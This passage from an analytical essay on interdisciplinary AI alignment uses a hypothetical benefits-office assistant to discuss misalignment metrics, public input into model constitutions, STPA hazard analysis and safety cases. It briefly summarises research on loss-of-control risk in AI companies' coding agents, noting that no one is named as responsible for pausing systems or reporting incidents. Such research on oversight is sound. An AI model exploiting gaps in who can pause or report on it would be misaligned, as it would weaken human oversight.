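If the assistant recommends applying only to the "likely" group, 90 per cent of the applications succeed, but it reaches only 64 per cent of the 140 people who qualify. If it adds the "might" group, it reaches 93 per cent of them, but only 65 per cent of the applications succeed. Choosing some of the "might" group at random doesn't help, because the assistant can include at most a quarter of them to meet the agency's requirement but must include at least nine-tenths to meet the claimants' requirement.

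The two sides have to choose between their percentages only because the assistant knows too little. Suppose it asks everyone in the "might" group one more question, about their tenancy, and uses the answers to pick out 45 people, 38 of whom qualify. It then recommends that 145 people apply, 128 of whom qualify. As a result, 88 per cent of the applications succeed, and the assistant reaches 91 per cent of those who qualify.

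More information doesn't always help. The agency also wants the assistant to alert its fraud team whenever claimants contradict their forms, while claimants want to ask for advice without setting off an investigation. In one test conversation, a woman who claims as a single person asks whether it matters that her boyfriend stays most weekends. The assistant will fail to meet one of these requirements whether or not it reports her.

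They might still reach an accommodation. For example, people could ask general questions without giving their names, and the assistant would warn them before a conversation became part of a claim. A programmer can test this too by checking that no anonymous conversation reaches the fraud team and that every named one starts with the warning.

The weakness is that an analyst could write both definitions in an afternoon without meeting any claimants. Claimants might care most about something that neither definition covers, such as whether the assistant works on an old phone. The agency also still decides which requirements to accept.

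### Putting a number on disagreement

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) have tried to measure such conflicts in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*. They define misalignment in a group of people and AI systems as the chance that two members picked at random have incompatible goals, and calculate it separately for each subject the members care about. For each pair, the modeller chooses a number from 0 to 1 for how far the goals conflict, then multiplies it by the square root of the product of two weights, which represent how much each member cares about the subject.

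One of their examples has a customer, a shop and the shop's AI recommender. For household goods, the customer's goal is to avoid impulse buying (weight 0.6), and the recommender's goal is the largest possible bill (weight 1.0). The conflict between these goals is 0.9, so this pair scores 0.9 × √(0.6 × 1.0), or about 0.70. The average over all three pairs is 0.42. For groceries, where all three have much the same goals, the average is 0.09.

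The separate scores are more useful than calling the whole recommender "misaligned", because they would direct the shop to its late-night clearance offers rather than its grocery lists. But the modellers chose the weights and conflict values themselves, so the scores mostly reflect their own judgement.

The formula also gives misleading scores when one powerful party deals with many people. With 98 identical customers, one shop and one recommender, the household score falls from 0.42 to 0.02 because nearly every random pair consists of two customers who agree with each other, even though the recommender treats each customer as before. A benefits agency with thousands of claimants would look almost perfectly aligned for the same reason. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out power relations. An analyst could avoid this particular problem by comparing the agency directly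 with its claimants.

### Asking the public

A company can't invite millions of chatbot users to a workshop, so in 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked a sample of the public to write a model's constitution, the list of principles used to train it. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, though they excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants could submit statements about how a chatbot should behave and vote on one another's. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant statements.

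The researchers then used the votes to sort participants into two opinion groups. They estimated the share of each group that agreed with each statement, multiplied the two shares to get a score, and kept the statements that scored above about 0.72. Suppose one group is twice the size of the other, and a statement has the support of 95 per cent of the larger group and 40 per cent of the smaller one. About 77 per cent of all participants support the statement, but it scores 0.38 and is rejected.

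*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring only partly avoids this, because it protects a minority only if it is large and united enough to form its own group. If 5% of participants are disabled and they are spread across both groups, they can't block anything.

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well at language and mathematics. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful but slightly preferred Anthropic's version for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 comparisons in 100.

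It is hard to tell why bias fell, because the researchers had also merged repeated ideas in the public's document, while Anthropic's kept its repetitions. That editing may have contributed. They didn't directly measure whether either model followed its principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. They also removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because their chatbot couldn't report anything. An assistant connected to a fraud team can, so the benefits office would have to reinstate the question of whether it should.

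Later work has used the public's constitution mainly to evaluate models. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) used an AI judge to compare several small models against the constitution's clauses. The top-ranked model was trained on the preferences of a panel chosen to resemble the American public, but an AI judge's ranking doesn't show that the public would agree.

OpenAI tried a different method in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts, and an AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec, then adopted some and rejected others. But it chose the prompts and didn't check the final proposals with participants. Also,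 if the AI model misread the Spec in a way that happened to match public opinion, the 80 per cent figure would overstate how closely the Spec itself matches that opinion.

Companies do not normally use public input to write these documents. When Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier models, but did not mention a public vote. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that companies have explored democratic methods but have not meaningfully adopted them.

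In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a continuing process for publicly owned national models. A committee would mark each provision of a model's constitution as settled, contested or deliberately left open. Contested provisions would include the minority's wording alongside the majority's, with equal standing. To count as contested, a disagreement must survive informed discussion, belong to a recognisable group and concern values, not facts. The benefits office's dispute over reporting would probably qualify, but the dispute over percentages would not, because asking one more question resolved it.

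Beltoft and colleagues tested the process in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers. It usually kept harmful provisions out even when 55 per cent of citizens tried to get them in. But they assumed that every developer acts in good faith. When developers held three-quarters of the seats, the process worked however many citizens were malicious. It failed when there were no developers on the committee and most citizens were malicious. These results are a poor argument for public input, because the public is supposed to be a check on developers. Beltoft and colleagues themselves warn of "participation washing", in which the committee collects people's views and ignores them.

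### Treating people as part of the system

Even a good requirement achieves little if nobody notices when the system breaks it. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a systems engineering method for finding such gaps, and it treats people and organisations as parts of a control system. A manager gives caseworkers instructions and learns the result from their reports, much as a thermostat controls a boiler using readings from a thermometer.

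*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. Next, they work out how each control action could be unsafe, for example if it came too late or not at all. Finally, they trace what might cause each unsafe case.

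At the benefits office, one loss is that somebody who qualifies goes without money. Caseworkers are supposed to correct the assistant's bad advice, and they hear about mistakes through appeals. But people the assistant advises not to apply never get a decision, so they have nothing to appeal. The assistant could meet its target and the caseworkers could answer every appeal on time without anyone discovering these mistakes.

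The office could add the missing feedback by phoning 200 of these people each month and checking their cases. In the earlier test, after the extra question, 12 of the 855 people whom the assistant advised not to apply did qualify, so about three of the 200 should qualify. If ten do, the assistant is doing worse in use than in the test.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company whose coding agents work on its own software. They found that published safety frameworks and laws named nobody as responsible for four kinds of control action, including pausing a system and reporting incidents. Companies may have assigned these jobs without saying so, but no test of a model would have revealed the omission.

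The method can also find social harms. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Delos Santos and colleagues (2023) applied STPA and another engineering method to image generators, from data preparation to everyday use, and found ethical hazards that neither method was designed to look for. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports that filters that block English words may change the vocabulary people use, a hazard that seems to have been new.

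These studies show that STPA produces a longer list of hazards, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found causes that less structured analysis may miss. None of them shows that a company prevented harm by acting on the list. Carlucci and colleagues also acknowledge that different analysts can draw different control structures. SSM has the same difficulty, because two facilitators may choose different models. Interviews with 30 practitioners for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) suggested that the structure would be useful but hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry.

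Somebody also has to decide what counts as a loss. *E-LENS* (2025) notes that STPA's definition is broad enough to include loss of fairness, but an agency that draws up the list alone may include only money paid to ineligible people. The claimant's root definition would add money that eligible people never received.

### Making the whole argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and others, including carmaking and healthcare, later adopted it. It suits a mixed team because each claim can rest on a different kind of evidence. The benefits office's case might include these claims:

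| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant can't alter a claimant's record | A proof about the software that controls access |
| It recommends applying to at least 90 per cent of people who qualify | The test on 1,000 past cases |
| The office finds and corrects bad advice within a month | Results of the phone calls, and records of what staff did about them |
| Claimants know when the fraud team may see what they write | Interviews with claimants after they have used the assistant |

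A mathematician can supply the first piece of evidence and an interviewer the last, but neither can replace the other. Someone must also argue that the four claims together are enough. Feakins and colleagues found that one published sketch of an AI safety case gave evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two. The benefits office's case also has a gap, because it doesn't mention people who can't use a computer.

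Safety cases for advanced AI have attracted much interest since 2024. UK AISI has produced templates, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues object that most of this work assesses only whether a finished model is safe to release. In aviation, engineers start the safety argument at the design stage and continue it until the aircraft is retired. They trust an aircraft because of decisions they made throughout its development, and testing it without a crash is only part of the evidence.

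They also criticise a suggestion that evidence about an organisation's culture matters only for less capable systems. They argue that the more capable and opaque a system is, the more its safety may depend on the organisation running it. This seems right, since such a system is harder to judge by testing.

The main danger is what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that only approves what an organisation already planned to do. The benefits office could write its table in a day, file it and never phone anyone. The long use of safety cases in dangerous industries is also weaker evidence that they work than it looks, because those industries have inspectors and accident investigators as well.

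*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases rely on stable designs and known ways of failing, which is a problem for AI. If the supplier updates the assistant's model, the office has to repeat its test, but the proof still holds if the access software hasn't changed. Keeping the proof and the test as evidence for separate claims makes it clear which work to redo.

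### Who would do the work?

The most familiar proposal is to put both kinds of researcher on one team. The wartime OR groups did this with great success, but they also worked beside the people who used their results, and the decline at Garston suggests this mattered. We can't tell from that history how much the mix of disciplines contributed. In AI, the public constitution needed people who could run a consultation and people who could train a model, so a mixed team can at least produce something neither group could alone. But nobody has tested whether such teams generally do better work.

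Funders can encourage people from other fields to take part. UK AISI's Alignment Project offers grants of up to £1 million to researchers from any discipline. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and that the winners' fields include mathematics, economics and cognitive science. This is good evidence that a call open to all disciplines attracts applicants from many fields, but it doesn't show that they work together, since researchers from different fields can win grants for separate projects.

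The call's subject is also narrower than its list of disciplines. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* covers how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and how to design systems that don't attempt them. A study of how an assistant affects a benefits office would probably not fit. The institute pays for research on AI's effects on society through a separate programme, whose first 20 grants came to about £4 million (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). Having two programmes makes it easier to find expert reviewers for each subject, but gives applicants less reason to combine the subjects.

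Publishing failures from real use is a plausible idea, but little evidence supports it. OR's practice prizes led to the publication of applied work, but only successes. An alignment journal could invite the benefits office to report that its phone calls found ten people when the test had predicted three, and to explain why. OpenAI did something somewhat similar when it described public proposals it had rejected, though those were decisions rather than failures in use. Companies have reasons to keep their failures private, so funders or regulators might have to require publication in exchange for something the companies want.

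The evidence for using reviewers from both sides is slightly better. Appointing suitable editors opened the leading American information systems journal to qualitative research, though this is only one journal in a different field. Mixed review could also make matters worse if each reviewer demanded a complete paper of their own kind, one wanting a theorem and the other forty interviews. An editor could prevent this by asking each reviewer to judge only the claims they understand and whether the paper connects its claims properly.

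Any of these arrangements can exist in name only, with each side working as before. Most of the combined projects in Mingers's survey of OR practitioners mixed hard methods with other hard ones, or soft with soft. An AI company could hold a public consultation and then train the model it had already planned, or add a sociologist to a grant application to write a final chapter that no engineer reads. In the benefits office, by contrast, the programmers added a question because of the claimants' requirement, and the caseworkers took on 200 phone calls a month because of the hazard analysis. A funder could ask any team that calls its project interdisciplinary for one example of a decision that one side changed because of what the other had found.
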